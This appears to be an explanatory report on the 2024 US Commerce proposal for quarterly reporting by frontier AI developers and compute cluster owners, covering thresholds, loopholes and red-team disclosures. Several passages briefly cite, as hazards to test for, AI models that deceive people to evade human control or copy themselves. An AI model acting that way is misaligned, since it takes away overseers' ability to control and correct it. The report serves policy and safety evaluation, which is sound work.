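# The 2024 US proposal for quarterly reports on frontier AI development

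## Where the proposal came from

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, proposed a reporting rule for companies that train the largest AI models or assemble the largest computing clusters. Each quarter, a company with such a project under way or planned for the next six months would have had to notify BIS by email and then answer the questions BIS sent back. BIS proposed the rule because President Biden had instructed the Commerce Department, in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, to collect this information. The legal authority to collect it came from the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the President gather information from industry for the national defense.

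The proposal received little press coverage. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) wrote that this was because the measure was dry and procedural, and required little more than an occasional email. He still thought it might be the most significant American regulation of AI so far, because BIS could learn so much from the answers.

### Training runs, operations and clusters

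A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which determine what it produces in response to a given input. A large model has many billions of them. A developer starts with weights that are close to random, feeds the model text or other data, and has computers adjust the weights a little at a time so that the model's predictions improve. This process is a training run, and a frontier training run is one at about the scale of the largest yet carried out. In its notice in the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily journal of rules and proposals, BIS defined "training run" broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. The definition covers both pre-training, the long first phase, and the fine-tuning that follows, in which developers adjust the model's behavior, for instance by using people's ratings of its answers.

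An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) counts both operations on whole numbers and floating-point operations, which work on numbers that may have a fractional part and that a computer stores to a limited precision. BIS proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) for a training run.

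There are three reasons to count operations rather than dollars or days. A developer can estimate the total before training begins, from the size of the model and the amount of data. The total also stays about the same whether the developer uses many chips for a month or fewer chips for a year, while the price and duration may change a great deal. Finally, models trained with more computing power have tended to be more capable, though the link is loose because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

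The order's definitions suggest another reason for counting operations. Biden was concerned about "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against many targets; and evading human control through deception. Nobody can test a model for these abilities before it exists, but the number of operations is available in advance and can serve as a stand-in. BIS offered little argument of its own for the measure. In discussing small businesses, its Federal Register notice said that crossing the thresholds takes vast computing power, which small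 firms do not typically have, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the order's lowest threshold.

A computing cluster is a set of machines linked by a fast network so that they can share the work of a single training run. A cluster's size is measured by the number of operations it can perform per second, and a training run's size by the total number of operations it uses. Dividing that total by the cluster's speed gives the shortest time in which the cluster could finish the run. Real runs take longer because no cluster works at its theoretical maximum throughout. The company that owns a cluster may not be the one developing a model on it, since a cloud provider can rent out machines without training anything itself. A government that asked only developers would therefore not learn directly what hardware exists or where it is.

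Officials have several reasons to ask about a training run before it produces a model. Once the weights exist, a thief who copies them has the model without paying for the training, so officials should find out about a developer's security before or during the run. If they know that a large model is coming, they can also prepare questions and find people who understand the answers. Bullock said that an agency has to collect some information to learn what to request and what it means. But a plan is weaker evidence than a finished model, because companies postpone, enlarge and abandon runs.

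### What section 4.2(a) told Commerce to collect

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose separate reporting duties on AI developers and holders of computing clusters. The White House's stated aim was to ensure that the country always had safe and reliable AI, including for defense and critical infrastructure.

Companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models, or showing an intent to develop them, had to report on three matters:

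- their ongoing or planned work to train, develop or produce such models, including the physical and cybersecurity protections that kept the training process safe from sophisticated threats
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing that tries to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, together with the steps the company had taken to meet safety objectives

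The red-team tests were to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce agency, had not yet written. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on whether the model could make it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons; discover software vulnerabilities and build exploits for them; use software or tools to influence real or virtual events; or copy or spread itself.

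The duty to report clusters applied more widely, to any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster, whether or not they trained models on it. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Biden left it to the Secretary to define which models and clusters were large enough to be covered, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. He set interim thresholds for use until then.

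Section 4.2(a) was a demand for information and did not let Commerce license a model or stop a training run. Developers had to provide the information "on an ongoing basis". That wording mattered later because the tool Commerce had was a survey, which describes an industry at one date.

### BIS and the survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is best known for controlling exports of sensitive technology, but it also surveys American industries that the military depends on. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the President obtain information from any person by regulation, subpoena or other means, including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. BIS exercises that power by delegation. In one typical survey, it examined how much critical US supply chains relied on older types of chip from Chinese manufacturers. Bullock found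 that BIS had also assessed the artificial intelligence industry once before, in 1994.

Under Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, anyone who receives one of these surveys must answer it completely and on time. A willful failure to do so can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. BIS treats the answers as confidential. The duty to answer begins only when BIS sends out a survey, as the law firm Winston & Strawn stressed to its clients in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024). A company that doesn't receive one doesn't have to report anything, however large the model it is training, so BIS has to know which companies to ask.

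The 90 days ran out on 28 January 2024, and BIS met the deadline with a survey of the usual kind. On 26 January it sent a mandatory questionnaire to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. That same day the law firm Akin reported, in *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had spoken of such a survey at an event held by Stanford University's Hoover Institution. According to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, from the news site Techstrong.ai, she said companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model". She was describing a standing duty triggered by each new model, which a single questionnaire could not impose.

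Three days later, the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that Commerce had used the DPA to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report, especially on their safety tests. It did not mention a survey. The connection became clear to outsiders only in September, when BIS gave the survey's date in its proposal. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) inferred that the January announcement had referred to this survey.

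Little is public about who received the survey. BIS described the recipients by their activity and did not name them, and Bullock could say only that it went to "selected AI companies". The number was presumably small. BIS estimated in September that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the proposed rule's thresholds for models and clusters, but the survey also went to companies that were only planning a model. Some recipients answered. In October 2024 the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that companies had told Commerce about the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they had. The Department of Commerce published the same account. Neither statement identified a company, gave a number or described a result, so an outsider cannot judge how complete the answers were or what the government learned from them.

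### The proposal of September 2024

On 9 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it wanted to turn the one-time January questionnaire into a regular one. In its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), BIS called the questionnaire a "pilot survey". The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 11 September, and the public had until 11 October to comment. BIS asked in particular for views on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how it should collect and store such sensitive data.

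A US agency that wants to make a regulation usually has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. It may then issue a final rule, with or without changes, or drop the matter, and only a final rule creates legal duties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its survey regulations in March 2015, in *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950*, and issued the final rule that July. The 2024 proposal would have added section 702.7 to those regulations. This section would have created a new kind of duty, because companies above the thresholds would have had to report to BIS without waiting for a questionnaire.

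BIS justified the proposal almost entirely by the needs of the defense industry, as it had to when relying on the DPA. It wrote in the Federal Register that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to improve the accuracy and maneuverability of their equipment. Makers of satellites and radar used it to pick signals out of noise, and developers of security software used it to respond faster to cyberattacks. Dual-use foundation models could make all these products more capable, and other countries were working to build them into their own defenses. The government therefore needed to know whether American defense companies would be able to get such models. That meant knowing how many US companies were developing them, planned to develop them or had the hardware to do so, and what the models were like. Officials could then decide whether to stimulate development or support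 particular types of model.

BIS also wanted to know whether the models were reliable and secure enough to use. A weapon or vehicle that relies on an unpredictable model may cause a fatal accident, so the government needed to know how developers trained their models to respond to different inputs and how they had tested them. The government also needed to know about the developers' cybersecurity, because a hostile actor might disable or manipulate a model.

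BIS's last reason was that foreign adversaries or non-state actors might misuse the models, for example to develop weapons. It therefore wanted the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, on the same four subjects as in the executive order. It would use the results to judge whether the government should invest in countermeasures and whether safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate.

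Only some of these reasons require early notice. To foresee a shortage of models or check that a training process is secure, officials have to hear of a run before it ends, and preferably before it starts. Developers have no test results to report until they have at least a partly trained model. But all the reasons require current information, and BIS justified regular reports by arguing that policy decisions required an "ongoing assessment" of the AI industry. Bullock considered ongoing assessment the real break with earlier practice under section 705, which had mostly produced one-time studies of an industry. Mayer Brown expected the reports to serve also as a basis for new licensing controls on AI, a use BIS had not stated explicitly.

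BIS never made the rule final. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. In 2026, the survey regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 CFR Part 702* still ended at section 702.6.

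## Which training runs and clusters counted

The proposed rule placed its duty on any "covered U.S. person" who was engaged in an "applicable activity" or planned to engage in one within six months. In the Federal Register, BIS listed two such activities:

- conducting any AI model training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with data center networking faster than 300 gigabits per second between its machines, and with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training

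Either activity was enough, so a developer renting machines might have had only a run to report, and its cloud provider only a cluster.

BIS wrote "any AI model", so the notification requirement did not depend on the kind of model. Training a weather model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have triggered a notification, even though BIS intended the rule for dual-use foundation models and planned to ask mainly about those.

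President Biden's order covered everyone who possessed a large cluster, but the proposed rule covered only those acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one. Read literally, the rule would not have required a report from a company that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect and never enlarged it. BIS probably didn't intend this, because elsewhere in the notice it described the rule as applying to those who "acquire, develop, or possess" clusters.

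### Counting the operations in a run

Training consists largely of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, repeated an enormous number of times. Engineers call this calculation a multiply-accumulate and write it D = A × B + C. Because chips perform it in a single step, a company might have counted it as one operation, halving its total. BIS prevented this with a note to the rule that counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, as the industry usually does.

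The standard estimate for a language model shows how the count works. The training data consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computers perform about one multiply-accumulate per weight to make a prediction, and about two more per weight to work out how the weights should change. That makes three multiply-accumulates, or six operations, per weight per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly

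6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, gives the same figure. The training run came to 38% of the threshold, and Meta released the model less than two months before BIS published its proposal.

Biden's order had also set a threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data such as DNA. BIS left this threshold out of section 702.7 and wrote that it would cover these models in a separate survey, but gave no date. The survey would have reached a different group of developers. About 100 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which were widely used for AI training in 2024, could perform 10²³ operations in a month, and a well-funded university laboratory might have that many.

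The case for counting operations is also less clear in biology. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, noted that data quality matters more there and that researchers have much less evidence that more computing power reliably produces a more capable model. In July 2024, they knew of one biological model that probably exceeded the lower threshold.

### How large a cluster had to be

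A cluster exactly at the threshold, working at its theoretical maximum, would complete 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days. At 40% utilization, which is more realistic because chips wait for data and for each other, the same run would take about 29 days. A cluster half the size would take 58 days. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the run.

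The number of chips in such a cluster depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less exact numbers. BIS specified "without sparsity", which excludes a shortcut for networks with many zero weights. When NVIDIA (2022) announced the H100, it said the shortcut doubles the chip's maximum speed. The final specifications NVIDIA published later include the shortcut, so the speeds in this table are half the published ones.

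| Number format | Maximum per H100, without sparsity (operations per second) | H100s needed for 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| TF32, a shortened 32-bit format | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ | about 202,000 |
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | about 50,500 |

BIS did not specify which of these formats to use, so a company with 100,000 H100s would have been just under the threshold at 16 bits and at almost twice the threshold at 8 bits. The phrase "theoretical maximum" favors the fastest format, and "for AI training" limits the choice to formats usable for training. NVIDIA designed the H100 to train in a mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so the cautious reading would have been to use the 8-bit figure, which puts the threshold at about 50,500 chips. Precision matters less for the training-run threshold, since 8-bit and 16-bit operations each count as one.

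The networking condition is also loose. BIS required the machines to be "transitively connected", so two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, even without a direct link. But BIS did not specify whether the threshold of 300 gigabits per second applied to each link or to a machine's links combined. A server with eight links of 200 gigabits per second each would meet the threshold only if its links were counted together.

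According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the largest known AI data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. That is about fifteen times the threshold at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilization, the whole data center could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two days.

### Who was a covered U.S. person

BIS defined "covered U.S. person" to include US citizens and lawful permanent residents, any individual located in the United States, and any entity organized under US law, including its foreign branches. The entity did not have to be a business, and BIS's definition of "company" mentioned academic institutions and research centers.

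The definition depends on who carries out the run and where that organization is incorporated. The location of the computers doesn't matter. Suppose a foreign parent company has a subsidiary incorporated in Delaware. If the subsidiary conducts the run, it must notify BIS, even if the machines are abroad. If the parent conducts the run from its home country, the parent has no duty under this rule, even if it rents the machines in Texas. The Texas provider would have to report its cluster, but section 702.7 did not require it to report what a customer was training. (Biden's order dealt with foreign customers of American cloud providers in a separate provision.)

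The proposal is harder to apply to shared projects. If engineers at the Delaware subsidiary write the training software and the parent pays for the run and owns the weights, it is unclear which company is "conducting" the run. The engineers are themselves covered persons if they live in the United States, though BIS presumably did not expect individual employees to send notifications. American companies' operations abroad raise a similar difficulty, because a foreign branch is part of the company and therefore covered, while a subsidiary incorporated abroad is a separate entity and is not covered.

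### Where one run ends and another begins

Biden's order applied to any *model* trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whereas BIS applied its threshold to a training *run*. Its broad definition of a training run included fine-tuning but left unclear whether to add together the operations of successive stages.

One company might pre-train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and another might fine-tune it with 10²⁴. If each stage counts as a separate run, the second company is far below the threshold and does not have to notify BIS. If the model's whole history counts, the second company must notify BIS, and so must every small firm that adapts the same model. BIS expected the rule to affect only companies with very large resources, which fits better with counting each stage separately.

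But treating every stage separately makes the threshold easy to avoid. A developer could pre-train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, pause, and continue with another 5 × 10²⁵ on similar data. The finished model would have used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, but neither stage would have crossed the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) described this maneuver and found that Biden's order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Lawmakers elsewhere had been more definite. The European Union's AI Act uses the "cumulative" amount of computation, and its recitals mention fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have separately covered fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, if the original model was already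 over the main threshold. The two-stage model would have escaped this test because it was below the main threshold after its first stage.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting later training only when it uses more than 15% as much computation as the original training. They derived the figure from a published formula relating training computation to a model's prediction error. By that formula, about 14.4% more computation lowers the error by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement distinguishable from chance. The 15% rule would cover the two-stage run and exempt ordinary fine-tuning, which typically uses less than 1% as much computation as pre-training. Heim and Koessler preferred to count pre-training alone. They pointed out that developers fine-tune the same model many times, often at different companies, and that measuring every version would take a lot of work for a small correction.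 The largest fine-tuning share they knew of for a general-purpose model was about 14%.

Their argument is weaker for the long reinforcement learning that developers now use to improve reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor what scored well, sometimes for months. A developer adding 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations a month would pass the threshold in the seventh month if all seven months count as one run. If the developer releases an improved version every few weeks, it could argue that each version completed a run, and BIS's definition does not settle whether that is correct. BIS also did not address the operations spent on generating the attempts, which can be a large part of the total and look much like ordinary use of the model. The natural reading includes these operations because they are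 part of how the model learns.

Splitting a training run among data centers does not lower its total, because the operations count wherever they take place. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* names Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as models that their developers trained across multiple clusters. It is less clear whether linked sites form one cluster. Biden's order had required the machines to be in a single data center, with networking above 100 gigabits per second. BIS raised the speed and dropped the words about a single data center. Two sites with 0.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second each, joined by a fast enough connection, would therefore seem to be one cluster above the threshold, but an owner could argue that "data center networking" means the network inside a building.

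### When an intention becomes a plan

BIS did not define "plans", although the six-month look-ahead depended on the word. The preamble to the proposed rule referred instead to "having the intent to develop" a model or cluster, and Biden's order had referred to companies "demonstrating an intent". These standards differ, since an executive may intend to train a much larger model next spring before anyone has a budget for it, and a company can demonstrate an intent in public without having settled on a date.

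The definitions at the end of the proposed rule include "knowledge", but the provisions that impose duties never use the word, so the definition has no effect. It may be left over from an earlier draft. The term has the same meaning as in BIS's export regulations, which includes awareness of a high probability that something will happen. The rule could have used this definition as a workable test, requiring a company to report a run once it knew that the run would very probably take place.

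A plan for a large run might be said to exist when researchers propose it, when managers approve the money, when someone reserves the chips, or when engineers set a starting date. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, and argued that companies have a strong incentive to calculate the size of such a run in advance. A company would therefore usually have documents showing when it committed to the run. Budget approval or chip reservation would have been a natural point for BIS to choose, and an investigator could have checked it afterwards.

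Even a precise definition would have left some uncertainty about size. A developer may approve a run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations with an option to extend it if the early results are good. Whether that counts as a plan to exceed 10²⁶ depends on how likely the extension has to be. A cautious company would have reported early and corrected the information later. A company that wanted to reveal as little as possible could have waited until it exercised the option, and BIS would have struggled to prove that it had broken the rule.

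### How many companies and models

In September 2024, BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. That is a wide range, given that BIS had surveyed the leading developers eight months earlier. BIS may have kept it vague to protect confidential answers. It expected the number to grow as the technology spread, but said that future changes to the thresholds might limit the growth.

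Public evidence from the time points to the low end for models. Heim and Koessler found no model that a developer had officially reported above 10²⁶ operations by July 2024, and Pistillo and Villalobos knew of none at the end of that year. The first in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted two publicly available models above the threshold and about 30 above 10²⁵ by April 2025.

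Outsiders could not tell whether some of the best-known AI models would have triggered the proposed rule, which covered training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 contains 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only two have estimates above 10²⁶. Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, is clearly above the threshold. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶, but Epoch AI labels it speculative and considers anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ plausible. Epoch AI gives no estimate for several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

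The number has probably risen quickly since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. In a 2026 summary of its research, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is only slightly more than Grok-3, although Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year over the long run. Developers may well have completed larger runs without publishing enough for an estimate.

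These figures are not a direct count of the notifications BIS would have received under the rule. Epoch AI counts publicly known notable models from any country and treats a base model and its later versions as one. BIS would have received notifications only from covered U.S. persons, but these would have included failed runs, unreleased models and planned runs. A company with five large runs would also have sent one notification a quarter, so the number of reporting companies would have grown more slowly than the number of models.

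### Is computing power the right trigger?

When BIS invited comments, several organizations objected to the thresholds or asked it to revise them. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Omaar (2024) called computing power "a poor measure of AI model risk". She argued that a model that took enormous computation may be harmless, while a more efficient one may be dangerous without reaching the threshold. She wanted BIS to set thresholds by performance and revise them as models improved. Performance thresholds would also have matched draft guidelines from the AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, which recommended assessing a model's risks from its capabilities.

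Heim and Koessler accept much of the premise. More computation tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean greater risk. Each link is imperfect, so they call computing power a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it as a first filter to find the few models that officials should examine more closely, but not to decide what safeguards a model needs. It suits that purpose because a developer can calculate it easily before training begins. Omaar's performance thresholds could not have triggered notice of a planned run, because they require a model to test.

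*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds like these for registration duties on the ground that a company caught by mistake only does some unnecessary paperwork. That is a good answer to the complaint that the thresholds cover harmless large models, but it doesn't address the complaint that they miss dangerous small ones, which the government would not be told about.

That second complaint has become stronger since 2024. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how a developer can raise a finished model below the threshold to the level of models above it by giving it more computing power each time someone uses it, for example to reason at length. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computation during use can usually replace about 99% of the computation in training. By that estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could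 match one trained with 10²⁶. This is expensive, however, and a weak model eventually stops benefiting from more time. A threshold that included computation during use would also depend on what each customer did with the model. The rule's cluster threshold would have helped a little, since it depended on what the hardware could do in training and applied even if the owner only used that hardware to run finished models.

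Biden's order told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds "as needed on a regular basis", and BIS repeated that commitment in its notice. Supporters of the rule also wanted the thresholds updated. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, endorsed computing power as an "interim and evolving threshold" in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). In its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, recommended regular updates to account for better algorithms and improvements made after pre-training.

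But the commitment doesn't specify whether the thresholds should rise or fall. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations each year, which is a reason to lower the thresholds, but cheaper chips let more and smaller companies reach any fixed number, which is a reason to raise them. BIS mentioned only that updates might limit the number of companies affected, which suggests that it expected to raise the thresholds. Because BIS had written the numbers into the text of section 702.7, it would ordinarily have had to amend the regulation to change them.

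Kumar and Manning studied a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far, covering every model within a factor of ten of it. Their median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, which an agency could plan for. But the threshold would work less well in a reporting rule than in a forecast, because a developer would have to know the size of its competitors' largest run to find out whether it had to report, and companies often keep that figure secret.

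## What developers would have had to disclose

The quarterly notification would mainly have let BIS know whom to question. Nearly everything of substance would have come in the company's answers.

### The notification

The proposed rule did not include a form for the notification. A company had to identify its applicable activities, including any planned for the next six months, but BIS did not ask for the size or start date of a training run or the location of a cluster. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it would prescribe the "form and manner" of submissions in instructions sent after it received a notification, so those instructions could not have governed the notification itself. The law firm Steptoe (2024) concluded that a notification could be fairly general. On that reading, a company might have complied by writing that it planned one training run above the threshold before 15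 October.

BIS could reject an incomplete notification, but the proposed rule did not define what made one complete. A company that left out an activity would clearly have broken the rule, but one that omitted only the activity's date or size might not have. This was a minor weakness, because BIS could ask for the details straight away and the company would have had 30 days to supply them.

In the preamble, the explanatory text before the rule, BIS described later reports as updates. A company that had completed the January survey would have reported only what had changed since, and a company with no changes could have sent a brief message saying so. The rule's text does not include this arrangement. It only lets companies affirm that they have no applicable activities, so a company in the middle of a long training run would have had to notify BIS again each quarter, and its later reports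 would have been limited to updates only if BIS limited its questions to what was new.

### The four topics

BIS would have had to ask developers about four topics. Three came almost word for word from President Biden's order: training activities and their protection, the ownership and security of model weights, and red-team results. The fourth was a catch-all for information about the safety and reliability of dual-use foundation models, or about activities or risks of concern to national security. BIS listed all four in its preamble as requirements of the order, but the order as printed in the Federal Register (2023) contains only three. A few lines later, BIS referred only to "obligations 1–3", so it may have added the catch-all late in drafting.

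A company would have had to describe the models it was training or planned to train, and how it protected training from "sophisticated threats", such as a foreign intelligence service tampering with the data or code. Once a company had notified BIS of one very large run, BIS could apparently have asked about its smaller models as well, because BIS's definition of a dual-use foundation model requires at least tens of billions of weights but no minimum number of operations. However, the preamble suggests that BIS intended the requirements only for models above its thresholds. The definition also covers models whose developers have added safeguards to keep users from accessing dangerous abilities.

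The company would have reported who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what physical and digital security protected them. The owner and the possessor may differ, for example when a cloud provider stores the weights for a developer. Possession matters little once a developer has published the weights, since anyone can download a copy. Biden had ordered a separate public consultation on models with published weights. Security still matters before the release, because a thief could get the model before the developer has finished testing it.

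None of the four topics mentions computing clusters, even though Biden's order had required reports on them. A company that only rented out machines would have notified BIS of a new cluster and then received questions about training, weights and red-teaming that might not apply to it. BIS could have asked for the cluster's location under the catch-all topic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) proposed a fifth topic covering the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters.

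### How far the questions could go

Under the proposed rule, BIS's questions "must address, but may not be limited to" the four topics, which most naturally means that BIS could ask about others too. Bullock thought this would give BIS "extremely broad and flexible information-gathering capabilities". The company would have had to respond to every question.

BIS could have added subjects from its ordinary industry surveys, which cover employment, finances, suppliers, investment and research. It could also have changed the questions each quarter without amending the regulation. That flexibility is useful in a fast-moving field, but it meant companies could not tell from the rule what they would have to disclose. Even the Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, asked BIS to describe the required information more clearly.

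The best public clue to BIS's questions comes from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group (SIIA, 2024). It asked BIS to refine its questions about general performance benchmarks and tests for dangerous capabilities, to consider whether a company had suitable safety measures, and to focus less on the idea of a "pause" in development. It also wanted the questions to reflect the real role of outside evaluators, who usually can't determine whether a model is fit for release. The January survey presumably asked about all these things.

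Section 705 of the DPA, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, set some limits on what BIS could request. It covers only information that is "necessary or appropriate" to administering or enforcing the act. A competent official must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must not already have adequate data from another agency. A developer might have objected that the data was duplicative if BIS had asked for test results the developer had already given to the AI Safety Institute. But these limits are loose, especially for an inquiry whose stated purpose was an ongoing assessment of the whole AI industry.

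According to Bullock, OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure and verify the continued availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. Mayer Brown expected BIS to use the answers to design licensing controls, which OpenAI's proposal would probably have prevented.

### The red-teaming provision

The rule covered how any "developed" dual-use foundation model had performed in "relevant AI red-team testing". "Developed" suggests a finished model, so the provision does not clearly cover the tests developers run on partly trained versions, which may give the earliest warning of a dangerous ability. BIS would have had to ask for those results under another topic.

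The rule also would not have required any tests. A company that had done no red-teaming would have had no results to report, and more thorough testing would have meant more to disclose and explain. This would have created a small incentive to test less, though developers have other reasons to test their models.

The proposal also left unclear which tests were "relevant". BIS defined red-teaming as any structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, from discriminatory outputs to risks of misuse, so the definition excludes few tests. Biden's order had been more specific. It referred to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and, until that was ready, to four hazards: biological weapons, software exploits, influence operations and self-replication. BIS left both the guidance and the hazards out of section 702.7.

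The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named the hazards in the proposal's preamble, where it wrote that the government required red-teaming results. In its press release, BIS also described red-teaming as testing for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But neither a preamble nor a press release imposes a duty on companies.

METR, a research nonprofit that had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release, proposed restoring both parts. Its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) added a reference to NIST AI 800-1, a draft guide to managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, and copied the four hazards from the order. Like BIS's proposal, METR's wording covered only tests that a company "has conducted", so it would not have required any testing. BIS could have asked about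 the hazards without METR's wording, so the main benefit would have been predictability. Developers would have known which results BIS wanted, and later officials could not have dropped a hazard without amending the regulation.

METR also found an ambiguity that BIS had copied from Biden's order. Companies had to describe their safety measures, "such as mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests", but on some tests a high score indicates danger. For example, a model might correctly answer 70% of a set of questions about making biological weapons, and only 30% after its developer trains it to refuse them. The training makes the model safer but lowers its performance on the test. METR proposed replacing "performance" with "safety". It called the point a technicality, and developers were unlikely to misread the rule. But the same problem affects the reported figures, because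 BIS could not interpret a score of 70% without knowing what earns a high score and whether the model was free to refuse.

METR suggested particular results that BIS could request:

| Subject | Results suggested by METR |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Scores on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge; experiments comparing how well people plan with and without a model's help |
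| Cyberattacks | Share solved of 40 professional-level hacking challenges; accuracy at detecting software vulnerabilities |
| Self-replication and AI research | Performance on self-replication and machine learning engineering tasks; a survey of how much employees expect AI progress to speed up |
| Robustness of safeguards | How often manual or automated attacks succeed |
| Security of weights | A checklist of protective measures at five levels defined by the research organization RAND |
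| Evasion of human control | How reliable the methods for detecting deceptive models are |

For the experiments with people, METR also wanted to know how experienced the participants were, how much time they had, and whether the developer had trained the model not to refuse harmful requests. It expected new tests to supplement or replace those on its list. SIIA warned that the benchmarks then in use were imperfect, could be gamed and would probably change. This is a good reason to put the hazards in the regulation and leave the particular tests to BIS's questions.

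### What else commenters wanted BIS to ask

Summaries of red-team results can hide the most important finding. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, gave the example of 100 biologists testing how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). Ten find that it helps by 20%, ten find no benefit, and the other 80 find a 10% benefit. The average is 10%, so a company that reports only the average conceals the ten worst results. The institute therefore wanted companies to submit raw data and anomalous results.

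The proposal would also have required developers to disclose anonymized profiles of the evaluators, including their field, experience, type of employer and any conflicts of interest. Testers who know little biology may miss a danger that an expert would notice.

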